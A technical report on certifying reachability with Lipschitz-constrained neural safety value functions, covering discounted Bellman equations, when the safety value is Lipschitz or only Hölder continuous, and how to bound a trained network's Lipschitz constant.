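# Lipschitz-constrained neural value functions for certifying reachability

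## What is a safety value function, and what would a Lipschitz bound add?

A safety value function assigns to each state of a controlled system a number that is positive when some choice of control can keep the system safe from then on, and negative when no choice can. The idea comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the branch of control theory for determining which states a controller can steer a system into or keep it out of. Engineers use such functions to decide where a robot, a drone or a car may operate and when a backup controller has to take over. They cannot compute the function exactly except for small systems, so they train a neural network to approximate it. It is then unclear how far to trust the network at states that nobody has checked. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast the network's output can change as the state changes, so a check at one state can be extended to a neighbourhood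 around it.

### A car and a wall

The state x of a system holds everything one needs to know about it now in order to predict what a given control will do to it. For a car heading straight at a wall, two numbers are enough: the distance d to the wall in metres and the speed v in metres per second. The dynamics are the rule x⁺ = f(x, u), which turns the present state x and a control u into the next state x⁺. Suppose the driver picks a deceleration u between 0 and 5 m/s² once a second, and the car stays put once it has stopped. Then

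d⁺ = d − v + u/2,  v⁺ = v − u.

A policy is a rule that picks a control in every state, such as "always brake as hard as possible".

The designer supplies the safety margin ℓ(x), a function that is positive exactly where the safety constraint holds. Here we can use ℓ(x) = d, the distance to the wall. A car 20 m from the wall and moving towards it at 20 m/s has a margin of 20, so the constraint holds. But the car needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m to stop under full braking, so it will hit the wall whatever the driver does. Fisac (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes the failure set, which contains the states that are themselves unacceptable, from the unsafe set, which contains the states from which the system can no longer avoid failure. The car is in the unsafe set but not yet in the failure set.

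The safety value closes this gap by looking ahead:

V(x) = sup over policies of inf over times t ≥ 0 of ℓ(x_t).

The infimum is the worst margin along the future trajectory, and the supremum selects the policy that makes this margin as large as possible. For the car, the best policy is full braking, which gives V = d − v²/10. With one-second steps, this formula is exact at speeds that are multiples of 5 m/s, so the examples below use those speeds. At 50 m and 20 m/s the value is 10, because the car stops 10 m short of the wall. At 20 m and 20 m/s the value is −20, because the model leaves out the crash and the car comes to rest 20 m beyond the wall. Many papers use positive values for danger, but below, positive always means safe. If wind or another driver also acts on the system, the definition includes the worst case over these disturbances, as in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical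 Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

The safe set consists of the states with V ≥ 0, from which some control keeps the margin from ever falling below zero. It is invariant, meaning that some control keeps the system inside it forever. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control*, prove that it is also the largest invariant set that respects the constraint. At any state outside it, V is negative, so every control eventually lets the margin fall below zero, and no invariant set inside the constraint can contain that state. Their result concerns the exact V and may not hold for an approximation.

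### Why computing it leads to learning

Nobody wants to search over all policies and all infinite futures. The definition has a recursive form that avoids this:

V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max_u V(f(x, u)) }.

The worst margin from now on is the smaller of the margin now and the worst margin from the next step on. For the car at (50, 20), full braking leads to (32.5, 15), where V = 32.5 − 22.5 = 10, and min{50, 10} gives 10 again. An equation that relates the value of a state to the value of its successor in this way is called a Bellman equation.

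The classical method solves the equation, or its continuous-time counterpart, on a grid of states. With 100 grid points per axis, the car needs 10,000 points and a system with six state variables needs a trillion. The drone race used to test the methods in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2024) has twelve state variables, so it would need 10²⁴ points. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) puts the practical limit at about five continuous variables, and *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues, 2026) still puts it at roughly six. Even when a grid is small enough to compute, its results can be wrong. *Computing Sound and Accurate Upper and Lower Bounds on Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability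 Value* (Tabbara, Badr and Sibai, 2025) points out that the usual solvers evaluate only the centres of the grid cells and don't account for the states in between, so they can label unsafe states safe.

A neural network can approximate the value function without a grid. Training samples states at random, computes the right-hand side of the Bellman equation with the current network, and adjusts the network to move its output at each state closer to that target. The trained network's output is the learned value V̂.

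The equation above is a poor training objective because V is not its only solution. Suppose ℓ never goes below −100. Then the constant function −100 satisfies the equation at every state, since min{ℓ(x), −100} = −100. A network that outputs −100 everywhere has zero training error but labels every state unsafe, including the safe ones. More generally, min{V, c} is a solution for any constant c. These false solutions err toward caution, because under the maximising control a solution never decreases along the trajectory and never exceeds ℓ, so the margin never falls below the solution's starting value. In the harder reach-avoid problem, the system must also arrive at a target. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example of this problem in which the corresponding equation has several solutions and the positive region of a false one need not match the true set.

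### The discounted equation and its price

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, made the problem learnable with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later times. The discounted safety Bellman equation is

V(x) = (1 − γ) ℓ(x) + γ min{ ℓ(x), max_u V(f(x, u)) }.

One can read 1 − γ as the probability that the episode ends now, in which case only the present margin counts. With probability γ, the episode continues and the old rule applies.

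What this buys is a contraction. Write T for the operation that takes a function V and returns the right-hand side. T is a contraction if applying it to any two functions shrinks the largest gap between them by a fixed factor below one. To see that it does, take two bounded functions V₁ and V₂. The term (1 − γ)ℓ(x) is the same for both and cancels. Taking the minimum with the same ℓ(x) cannot widen a gap between two numbers, and maximising over the same controls cannot widen it either. What remains is γ times a difference between V₁ and V₂ at some successor state, so

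max over x of |TV₁(x) − TV₂(x)| ≤ γ × max over x of |V₁(x) − V₂(x)|.

Each discounted update shrinks the distance between any two value functions by at least a factor of γ, so there is only one solution, and repeated updates approach it from any starting function. With γ = 0.9, 44 updates reduce the initial error to below one per cent of its size; with γ = 0.99, it takes 459. Without the discount, the factor is 1 and the error need not shrink. This is why training on the undiscounted equation typically depends on a special initialisation or architecture, as Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) observe in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. The convergence theorem assumes exact updates at every state, so it suggests but does not guarantee that a network fitted to a sample of states will converge. Fisac and colleagues trained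 networks with the discounted update to learn safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions.

The drawback is that the solution is no longer V. For example, the car at 35 m and 20 m/s will overshoot by 5 m under full braking, and we can work backwards from the point where it stops.

| State (d, v) | ℓ | V | discounted value, γ = 0.9 | discounted value, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
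| (35, 20) | 35 | −5 | 2.02 | −4.25 |
| (17.5, 15) | 17.5 | −5 | −1.65 | −4.65 |
| (5, 10) | 5 | −5 | −3.78 | −4.88 |
| (−2.5, 5) | −2.5 | −5 | −4.75 | −4.98 |
| (−5, 0) | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

At γ = 0.9 the doomed car gets a positive value, because its large current margin outweighs a crash three seconds away. Discounting always errs toward optimism. Each update mixes in some of the present margin, which is never below V, so the discounted value is never below V either. This agrees with Hsu and colleagues, who guarantee that their discounted reach-avoid value gives a conservative set and note that the earlier safety-only version lacks that guarantee. The error vanishes as γ approaches 1, so practitioners raise γ during training. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, raise it from 0.9 to 0.99 in their baseline and fairly complain that γ controls both the stability of training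 and the accuracy of the answer.

Other formulations keep the sign exact at every γ. Solanki and colleagues replace the minimum over time with a running cost that accumulates only inside the failure region. Every safe state then has value zero, which is a problem here because a Lipschitz argument needs a positive value.

### What a Lipschitz constant adds

A function V̂ has Lipschitz constant L if, for all states x and y,

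|V̂(x) − V̂(y)| ≤ L ‖x − y‖,

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the two states. Suppose someone evaluates the network at x₀ and finds V̂(x₀) = 0.3, and suppose L = 2. At distance r from x₀ the output can have fallen by at most 2r, so

V̂(x) ≥ 0.3 − 2r,

which is positive whenever r is less than 0.15. One evaluation has settled the sign of the network at infinitely many states. In general the radius is V̂(x₀)/L, so it grows with the value at the sample and shrinks as the constant gets larger. If the samples lie densely enough, their neighbourhoods cover a whole region and the network is positive throughout it.

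Tabbara and colleagues apply the same method on their grids, but to the margin ℓ. They take the value of ℓ at the centre of a cell and subtract ℓ's Lipschitz constant times the cell's half-width, which gives a lower bound on ℓ for every state in the cell. This is easy because the designer wrote ℓ and usually knows its constant, whereas a network's constant takes work to find.

The radius also depends on the norm used to measure distance, which matters when the state mixes units. In the car's value V = d − v²/10, an extra metre of distance raises the value by 1, while an extra metre per second at 20 m/s lowers it by about 4. Yet a ball of radius 0.15 extends 0.15 m in distance and 0.15 m/s in speed, as if the two were equally far. Rescaling an axis changes both the Lipschitz constant and the shape of the region it covers, so the constant means little without the norm and the units.

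### Three claims that are easy to run together

Even if V̂ is positive everywhere within 0.15 of x₀, concluding that the system is safe throughout that region requires three separate claims.

- **Positivity:** V̂(x) > 0 for every state x near x₀.
- **Invariance:** the set where V̂ is positive is invariant, so from each state in it some control keeps the system in it.
- **Safety:** the states in that set are truly safe, so from each of them some control keeps ℓ from ever falling below zero.

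The Lipschitz bound can prove only that the network's output is positive, not that the positive set is invariant or safe. Suppose the network has learned the margin itself, V̂ = d, so its Lipschitz constant is only 1. At 20 m and 20 m/s it outputs 20, and the bound correctly shows that it is positive at every state within a distance of 20 of that state. Yet even under full braking the car goes to (2.5, 15) and then to (−10, 10), which is outside the positive set and through the wall. The inequality that defines L compares the network's outputs at two states and does not involve the dynamics f, so it cannot rule out that every control leads from a positive state to a negative one.

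Invariance alone does not guarantee safety either. A network that outputs 0.3 everywhere has Lipschitz constant zero, and its positive set contains every state. That set is invariant because the system can never leave it, but it includes the inside of the wall. A set can also be safe without being invariant. If V̂ is positive only within a distance of 1 from (50, 20), every state in its positive set is safe, but a car that starts there is near (32.5, 15) one second later, where V̂ is negative.

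Invariance and the constraint together give safety. If the margin is positive at every state of an invariant set, a system that starts there can remain there, with a positive margin at every step. Yang and colleagues call these two conditions forward invariance and constraint satisfaction, and stress that approximation errors in a learned value can break either one. Constraint satisfaction compares V̂ and ℓ at the same state, so a Lipschitz argument works well if ℓ also has a known Lipschitz constant. Invariance requires a condition on V̂ at the next state, so checking it requires f. One could also try to prove safety directly by bounding the gap between V̂ and the true V, but that requires trustworthy values of V at the samples and a limit on how fast V itself changes, which may not exist.

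This distinction matters in practice even for a system as simple as the car. Yang and colleagues trained a value network on the double integrator, a point mass whose acceleration is the control, which is the same system as the braking car. Before any correction, the region that the network marked as safe was larger than the true one. A Lipschitz check with a small enough radius would succeed at a state in the excess strip, because the network is positive there even though the state is unsafe. Wang and colleagues guard against this kind of error by requiring the learned value to exceed a small positive buffer instead of zero. That works if the buffer is larger than the network's error, but the size of that error cannot be determined from a Lipschitz constant for V̂.

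## Is the true discounted safety value Lipschitz?

A network with a limited slope can match the true value only where the true value stays within the same limit. If the true value jumps, every such network is off by at least half the size of the jump somewhere near the jump. The gap between two trajectories that start close together can grow by a factor of up to L_f per step, while the discount multiplies the weight of each further step by γ. When γL_f is below 1, the weights shrink faster than the gap can grow, so the discounted value has a finite Lipschitz constant. When γL_f is above 1, the value can be infinitely steep, and with no discount it can jump.

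### How far apart two trajectories can get

Let L_f be a Lipschitz constant for the dynamics, so that for any two states x and y and any control u

‖f(x, u) − f(y, u)‖ ≤ L_f ‖x − y‖.

Start the system once at x and once at y, and apply the same sequence of controls to both. One step multiplies the gap by at most L_f, the next step multiplies the result by at most L_f again, and after t steps

‖x_t − y_t‖ ≤ L_f^t ‖x − y‖.

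If the margin ℓ has Lipschitz constant L_ℓ, the two margins at step t differ by at most L_ℓ L_f^t ‖x − y‖. With L_f = 1.01, this bound grows 2.7-fold in 100 steps and about 21,000-fold in 1,000.

We can compare trajectories under the same controls because the value is a supremum over policies. A driver who starts at y can copy the best controls from x, so the value at y is at least what copying achieves, and the same holds with x and y exchanged. The argument fails for the value of a fixed policy, because the policy may pick different controls at x and y. L_f must then be the closed-loop Lipschitz constant, which limits how far the policy and the dynamics together can separate two states in one step. A policy that brakes only within 20 m of the wall has no finite closed-loop constant, since two cars a millimetre apart on either side of the 20 m mark get different controls. Its value can therefore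 jump even where the best achievable value is continuous.

For the braking car, with distance in metres and speed in metres per second, L_f is 1.618 while the car is moving. The bound L_f^t is pessimistic here because it applies the worst single-step growth at every step. After ten steps it allows the gap to grow 123-fold, but the real gap grows at most about tenfold, since a speed difference of 1 m/s adds only one metre of distance each second.

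### A discount that keeps the sign

For the reach-avoid problem, Li and colleagues apply the discount to the margins themselves. Let r be a function that is positive exactly in the target. Leaving out disturbances, their value is

V_γ(x) = sup over policies and times t of min{ γ^t r(x_t), min over s ≤ t of γ^s ℓ(x_s) }.

The factor γ^t is positive, so multiplying by it never changes a sign. For every γ between 0 and 1, V_γ is positive exactly when some policy reaches the target in finite time with a positive margin all the way. Recovering the right set therefore does not require raising γ during training.

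By the trajectory bound, the term γ^t r(x_t) differs between starting states x and y by at most L_r (γL_f)^t ‖x − y‖, where L_r is the Lipschitz constant of r. If γL_f < 1, this difference is at most L_r ‖x − y‖ for every t. The same argument applies to the terms in ℓ, and taking minima and suprema does not increase these bounds. So V_γ has Lipschitz constant max(L_r, L_ℓ), which does not depend on γ or L_f. With disturbances, the proof pairs the best control from one starting state with the worst disturbance from the other, which gives the same constant.

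The pure safety problem has no target, and the same trick does not work for it. Suppose we define the value as the infimum over t of γ^t ℓ(x_t). Along a safe trajectory with a bounded margin these terms shrink towards zero, so every safe state gets the value 0 and a Lipschitz check has nothing to work with. The reach-avoid value escapes this because it stops counting on arrival. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, trace the problem to the infimum. Discounting should make a later margin less likely to be the minimum, which means pushing it up, but multiplying a positive margin by a small number pushes it down. Their remedy is to subtract an upper bound M on the margin, discount the result, and add M back. In discrete time this gives

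Z(x) = M + sup over policies of inf over t of γ^t (ℓ(x_t) − M).

By the argument above, Z has Lipschitz constant L_ℓ whenever γL_f < 1, but its sign no longer exactly indicates safety, because the discount raises later margins towards M. For example, with M = 10 and γ = 0.95, a state whose trajectory has margin 1 now and −1 from two steps on has Z = 10 − 11 × 0.95² ≈ 0.07, which is positive even though the trajectory fails in two steps.

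### The slope of the discounted safety equation

The equation of Fisac and colleagues, V(x) = (1 − γ) ℓ(x) + γ min{ ℓ(x), max_u V(f(x, u)) }, needs a separate calculation because it mixes the present margin into every step. Suppose V has Lipschitz constant K. The value at the successor state then has constant L_f K, and the minimum has whichever is larger, L_ℓ or L_f K. The whole right-hand side has constant

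(1 − γ) L_ℓ + γ max{ L_ℓ, L_f K }.

We want a K that the update does not increase. If L_f is at most 1, K = L_ℓ will do. If L_f lies between 1 and 1/γ, setting the expression equal to K gives

K = (1 − γ) L_ℓ / (1 − γL_f).

If the updates start from a constant function, whose slope is zero, no update can raise the slope above K. The updates converge uniformly to the solution, so the solution also has Lipschitz constant K.

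With L_f = 1.01 and L_ℓ = 1, the bound is about 1.2 at γ = 0.95, 2.0 at γ = 0.98 and 100 at γ = 0.99, which is just below the threshold 1/L_f ≈ 0.9901. Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 during training therefore multiplies the bound by about 80. If the network follows the true value closely enough for its own Lipschitz constant to rise with the bound, the neighbourhood that one check can cover shrinks by the same factor.

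A system with no control can attain the bound. One example is x⁺ = min{2, 1.01x} on the interval from 0 to 2, with margin ℓ = 1 − x. The margin never rises along a trajectory, so the minimum is always the future value, and the equation reduces to a weighted average of margins, V(x) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t ℓ(x_t). Near x = 0 the slope of V has magnitude (1 − γ)/(1 − 1.01γ), which equals the bound. Only x = 0 is safe in this system, since every other state ends up past x = 1, yet at γ = 0.95 the equation gives a positive value to every state up to about 0.81.

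### The same condition in continuous time

In continuous time, the state follows ẋ = f(x, u). If f has Lipschitz constant a, the distance between two trajectories under the same control grows by a factor of at most e^{at}. A discount e^{−λt} offsets this growth when λ ≥ a. Li, Gong and Herbert (2026), in *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability*, prove that the continuous-time reach-avoid value is Lipschitz if λ > a, and that every positive λ gives the same zero level set. They use negative values for success, which doesn't affect the Lipschitz constant.

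El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, find the same condition for the problem of reaching a set. When it fails, the value is still Lipschitz over a finite horizon T, but its constant grows by a factor of up to e^{(a − λ)T}. With a = 0.1 and λ = 0.05 per second, this factor is about 20 for a one-minute horizon. Over an infinite horizon the factor is unbounded, and they prove only that the value is continuous. They remark that the avoidance version is analogous. This is true of the proofs, but over an infinite horizon the avoidance value is again 0 at every safe state.

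A finer time step does not make the condition γL_f < 1 easier to meet. With steps of length Δ, the discount factor is γ = e^{−λΔ} and L_f is at most e^{aΔ}, so γL_f < 1 whenever λ > a, for any Δ.

### How steep the value gets above the threshold

El-Hajj and colleagues prove continuity by splitting the trajectory at a late time, so that the tail has little weight and the part before it has a finite slope. *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning* (Harder and Peitz, 2024) derives an explicit rate from the same idea. It studies the usual reinforcement learning value, a discounted sum of rewards under a fixed policy, so its constant L is a closed-loop constant.

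Suppose two trajectories start a distance d₀ apart and no two states are more than D apart. The gap can grow as L^t d₀ only until it reaches D, which takes at least ln(D/d₀)/ln L steps. By that time the discount has fallen to (d₀/D)^β, where

β = ln(1/γ) / ln L.

If γL > 1, then β < 1 and the two values differ by at most a constant times d₀^β. The value function is then Hölder continuous with exponent β. It has no jumps, but it can be infinitely steep at a point, as the square root is at zero. At γL = 1, Harder and Peitz obtain Hölder continuity for every exponent below 1, but not for 1 itself.

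Their theorem is about sums, but the same split works for a discounted minimum. If B is the range of the margin, the terms at step t differ by at most γ^t times the smaller of L_ℓ L_f^t d₀ and B. Above the threshold, this bound is largest where the two quantities are equal, so the values of Z differ by at most B (L_ℓ d₀/B)^β. Z is therefore Hölder continuous with exponent β = ln(1/γ)/ln L_f. The same holds for the reach-avoid value V_γ if B and L_ℓ also bound the range and Lipschitz constant of r.

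The bound for sums cannot be improved without knowing more about the system. Harder and Peitz show this with a continuous-time system whose state grows as L^t x until it reaches a ceiling D. With a reward linear in x, the value changes by exactly as much as their bound allows. The discrete system x⁺ = min{2, 1.01x} above is of the same type. Its safety value is a discounted sum, so it also becomes infinitely steep at x = 0 once γ exceeds 0.9901. Another of their examples uses the map x⁺ = x^L on the interval from 0 to 1, with reward x. A state at 1 stays there, and every other state falls towards 0. The slope of the value at 1 is the sum of (γL)^n over all n, which is infinite once γL reaches 1.

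For certification, a small exponent is nearly as bad as a jump. The earlier network value of 0.3 with Lipschitz constant 2 gives a radius of 0.15. If we know only that the value changes by at most 2r^β over a distance r, with β = 0.1, the radius shrinks to 0.15^{10}, or about 6 × 10⁻⁹. With L = 1.5 and γ = 0.99, β is only 0.025, and halving the leading term of the bound requires bringing two states more than a trillion times closer together.

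Harder and Peitz also prove that adding a little Gaussian noise at every step makes the summed value differentiable. Their proof averages over the noise, but a safety value takes the worst case over disturbances, so it is not smoothed in this way.

### An example on both sides of the threshold

Li and colleagues illustrate their value with a one-dimensional system,

x⁺ = 1.01x + 0.01(u + w),

where the control u lies between −1 and 1 and the disturbance w between −0.5 and 0.5. The target is x < −1 and the constraint is x > −2. Up to a cap at ±10, r(x) = −(x + 1) and ℓ(x) = x + 2, so both have Lipschitz constant 1. The states that can reach the target safely are those between −2 and 0.5.

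The value near the boundary at 0.5 has a closed form that they do not give. From there the best control is u = −1 and the worst disturbance is w = 0.5, which leaves x⁺ = 1.01x − 0.005. Write e = 0.5 − x for the distance to the boundary. Then e⁺ = 1.01e, so each step moves the state away from 0.5 by one per cent of its distance. It is in the target once e_t exceeds 1.5 and violates the constraint once e_t reaches 2.5. Stopping at step t is therefore worth

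γ^t min{ e_t − 1.5, 2.5 − e_t }.

Since e_t = 1.01^t e and γ = 1.01^{−β}, with β = ln(1/γ)/ln 1.01, we can replace γ^t by (e/e_t)^β. Apart from a small rounding error, because t must be a whole number, this gives

V_γ(x) = C e^β, where C is the maximum over e_t of e_t^{−β} min{ e_t − 1.5, 2.5 − e_t }.

C is the same for every starting state short of the target. At γ = 0.95, β is 5.15, the best stopping point is e_t = 1.86, and C is 0.0147. At x = 0.4, a distance of 0.1 from the boundary, the value is 0.0147 × 0.1^{5.15}, or about 10⁻⁷.

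| γ | γL_f | β | value at x = 0.4 | value at x = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.960 | 5.15 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 0.98 | 0.990 | 2.03 | 0.0011 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.99 | 0.9999 | 1.01 | 0.024 | 0.0023 |
| 0.999 | 1.009 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 0 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

Below the threshold, β is greater than 1 and the value is flat near the boundary. Its sign is exact at γ = 0.95, but a trained network could not reliably reproduce that sign, because an approximation error of 10⁻³ is ten thousand times larger than the value at x = 0.4. Even a perfect network would give a poor certificate there. With Lipschitz constant 1, a value of 10⁻⁷ guarantees the sign only within 10⁻⁷ of the state, although the boundary is 0.1 away. This flatness widens the strip along the boundary that sampled checks cannot certify. A later section calculates the strip's width. Li and colleagues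 use certificates that follow whole trajectories, which the report also discusses later.

At γ = 0.99 the value is close to a straight line in e, and a check at x = 0.4 covers a radius of 0.024. The best γ in this example is just below the threshold, but finding it requires a tight bound on L_f. If an engineer can only prove that L_f is at most 1.05, the largest γ with a guaranteed Lipschitz constant is about 0.952, which gives a value close to the one in the first row of the table.

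Above the threshold, β is less than 1 and the value rises steeply from the boundary at x = 0.5. At γ = 1, it jumps there. The system needs 273 steps to reach the target from x = 0.4 and 735 from x = 0.499, but without a discount the delay doesn't lower the value, which stays at about 0.5 right up to the boundary. At x = 0.5, the control and the disturbance exactly cancel the drift, so the state never moves, r stays at −1.5, and the value is −1.5. If we cut the horizon at T steps, the value has a Lipschitz constant of at most L_f^T. The infinite-horizon value is the limit of these increasingly steep functions, and such a limit need not be continuous.

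The value can also jump when there is no target to reach. In the system x⁺ = min{2, 1.01x} with margin 1 − x, the undiscounted safety value is 1 at x = 0 and −1 at every other state. In both examples, the time until the outcome is clear grows without limit as the starting state approaches the boundary. The braking car, by contrast, stops within v/5 seconds, so its value V = d − v²/10 changes by at most 8 per m/s at speeds up to 40 m/s, even without a discount. The condition γL_f < 1 is therefore sufficient but not necessary, even for some systems with a large L_f.

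There is some evidence of jumps in more physical systems. Han and Yang (2023), in *On the Nonsmooth Geometry and Neural Approximation of the Optimal Value Function*, computed the undiscounted cost of swinging a pendulum upright. They conjecture from numerical results that the cost is discontinuous when the motor is too weak to lift the pendulum directly. This is only a related case, because their value sums costs over time instead of taking a worst case. They also prove that the cost has a kink where the pendulum hangs straight down, because swinging left and swinging right cost the same. A Lipschitz bound allows kinks, since it limits the slope without requiring it to be continuous.

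### Late failures

A small γ does different damage in the equation of Fisac and colleagues. Suppose the margin stays at 1 for k steps and is −1 from then on, whatever the control. At the moment of failure the value is −1. One step earlier it is (1 − γ) × 1 + γ × (−1) = 1 − 2γ, and each further step back multiplies its distance below 1 by γ again. At the start the value is

1 − 2γ^k.

The state is unsafe for every k, but the value is positive once γ^k drops below one half. This happens from k = 14 at γ = 0.95, from k = 69 at γ = 0.99 and from k = 693 at γ = 0.999. A larger present margin makes this error start at a smaller k. If the margin is 10 before it falls to −1, the value is positive from k = 2 at γ = 0.95.

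Requiring the value to exceed a positive buffer catches only failures that occur within a certain number of steps. At γ = 0.95, a buffer of 0.5 catches those within 27 steps. As the delay k grows, the value approaches 1, the value of a trajectory that never fails, so no buffer below 1 catches every failure. The discounted reach-avoid set of Hsu and colleagues errs toward caution instead. The two differ because, if 1 − γ is read as the probability that the episode ends at the current step, ending early counts as a success when the task is to avoid a crash and as a failure when the task is to reach a target.

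Chen and colleagues try to get accuracy without relying on γ. Their update takes the worst margin over a random number n of future steps and includes the network's estimate only with probability δ^n. Any δ below 1 makes the update a contraction, which keeps training stable. A separate parameter, which sets how far ahead the update looks on average, brings the solution close to the undiscounted value. The method cannot limit the solution's slope, because the undiscounted value it approaches may be discontinuous.

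With the equation of Fisac and colleagues, the two requirements on γ conflict directly. A Lipschitz guarantee needs γ below 1/L_f. At that limit, γ^k falls below one half when L_f^k exceeds 2, so the equation gives a positive value despite a failure of this kind if the failure is further ahead than the time in which a gap between trajectories can double. For L_f = 1.01, this doubling time is 70 steps. For the car, with its state in metres and metres per second, γ must be below 0.618, and a state only two steps from such a failure gets a positive value.

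Rescaling the car's speed relative to its distance helps somewhat. If a speed difference of 1 m/s counts as much as a distance of 10 m, L_f falls to 1.051, γ can go up to 0.951, and the value turns positive only for failures at least 14 steps away. But at γ = 0.95 the slope bound K is already 38, and a neighbourhood that extends 0.15 m in distance extends only 0.015 m/s in speed.

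## How tightly can a trained network's Lipschitz constant be bounded?

A check at a state x₀ shows that V̂ keeps the same sign within a distance of |V̂(x₀)|/L. If L is twice the true constant, the certified radius is half as large as it could be. If L is below the true constant, the certificate may be false. Nobody knows an efficient way to compute the exact constant of a large network, so certificates rely on upper bounds. The product of the layers' norms is the quickest bound to compute, but it is often far too large. A semidefinite program takes longer and can give a much tighter bound, though on some networks it gives no improvement.

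### Multiplying the layers' norms

A feed-forward network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the current vector by a weight matrix W, adds a bias, and applies an activation function to every entry. The last layer usually has no activation. The most common activation is the ReLU, relu(z) = max{0, z}.

Feed two inputs through a layer and follow the difference between them. The bias cancels, so a difference δ becomes Wδ. The spectral norm ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector, and the ReLU never widens the gap between two numbers. One layer therefore widens the gap by at most ‖W‖, and a network with m weight matrices has

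L ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W_m‖.

Multiplying the layers' norms can give a loose bound, as the absolute value shows. A network can compute it as |x| = relu(x) + relu(−x). The first layer maps x to (x, −x), which is √2 times as long, and the second adds the two entries, which also has norm √2. The product is 2, but the slope of |x| never exceeds 1. Applying the block again changes nothing, since |x| is already nonnegative. Five blocks in sequence therefore still have a true constant of 1, but the product is 32. With that bound, a network value of 0.3 would certify a radius of about 0.009 instead of 0.3.

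Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, explain that the product bound uses only the fact that the ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1, so it holds for every activation with that constant. If we replace the ReLU in the block with the absolute value, which also has constant 1, the block computes |x| + |−x| = 2|x|, and the bound of 2 is exact. With the ReLU, at most one of the two neurons is active at a time, so their slopes never add.

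### Spectral normalization and sound norms

The product bound requires the spectral norm of each weight matrix W, which programs usually approximate by power iteration. This method starts with a random vector v of length 1, then repeatedly multiplies it by W and then by Wᵀ, and rescales the result to length 1. Each round turns v further towards the direction that W stretches most, so ‖Wv‖ approaches ‖W‖.

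Spectral normalization uses power iteration during training to hold each layer's norm near 1. After every weight update, it runs one or a few rounds to update the unit vector v, then divides the weight matrix W by the estimated norm ‖Wv‖. It keeps v as the starting point for the next update because the weights change little between updates.

The estimate is too low until the iteration has converged, because ‖W‖ is the largest stretch over all vectors of length 1 and ‖Wv‖ is the stretch of just one of them. Suppose W is diagonal with entries 2 and 1, so ‖W‖ = 2, and the iteration starts from v = (0.1, 0.995). The estimate is 1.01 at the start and 1.19, 1.78 and 1.98 after one, two and three rounds. Dividing W by the estimate after one round leaves a layer with norm 1.68 instead of 1. Even small errors multiply across layers, so if every layer of a ten-layer network has norm 1.01 instead of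 1, the network's constant may be as high as 1.10.

A certificate needs an upper bound on each layer's spectral norm, and the simplest is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. But Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found that simple formulas of this kind overestimated each hidden layer's norm by a factor of 4 to 16, and the product over the layers by 10⁴ to 10¹⁰. Gram iteration tightens the Frobenius bound by replacing the matrix M with MᵀM, which squares the spectral norm, and repeating this n times. It then takes the Frobenius norm of the result and undoes the squaring with n square roots. For the diagonal matrix above, the bounds are 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001 after zero, one and two steps.

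The Frobenius norm of a matrix of rank r exceeds its spectral norm by a factor of at most √r, and after n steps of Gram iteration the square roots reduce this factor to r^(1/2^(n+1)). With r = 512 and the 12 steps that Murray used, the bound is at most 0.08 per cent too high. A practical routine is to train with power iteration and then run Gram iteration once on the final weights.

Convolutional layers, which a value network might use to process camera images, need separate treatment. Such a layer applies the same small set of weights, the kernel, at every position of its input. Programs often store the kernel as a small matrix and normalise it, but that matrix's norm is not the layer's norm. For example, the one-dimensional kernel (1, 1, 1) has norm √3, about 1.73, but on a constant signal each output away from the ends is three times the input. For signals of 100 entries with zeros beyond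 the ends, the layer's norm is 2.999.

A sound bound follows from treating the layer as copying out every patch of k neighbouring entries and multiplying each patch by the small matrix. If the kernel moves one position at a time, each entry appears in at most k patches, so copying increases the vector's norm by a factor of at most √k. The layer's norm is therefore at most √k times the norm of the small matrix, which here gives √3 × √3 = 3. For a 3 × 3 kernel, k is 9, so the bound may be up to three times too large. Syed and Hu point to Gram iteration and tensor-norm bounds as more advanced methods for convolutions.

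### What a semidefinite program adds

If a ReLU's input changes by Δz, its output changes by some amount a between 0 and Δz, so a(Δz − a) is never negative. This condition is stronger than |a| ≤ |Δz|, which the absolute value function also satisfies. That function can violate the stronger condition because its output can move in the opposite direction to its input.

For the |x| block, the inequality is enough to prove the exact constant by hand. Let x change by Δ, and let a and b be the resulting changes in relu(x) and relu(−x). The second neuron's input changes by −Δ, so a(Δ − a) ≥ 0 and b(−Δ − b) ≥ 0. Multiplying out confirms that

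Δ² − (a + b)² = (Δ − a + b)² + 2a(Δ − a) + 2b(−Δ − b).

No term on the right is negative, so the output change a + b is at most Δ. The proof depends on weighting each neuron's inequality correctly, here by 2.

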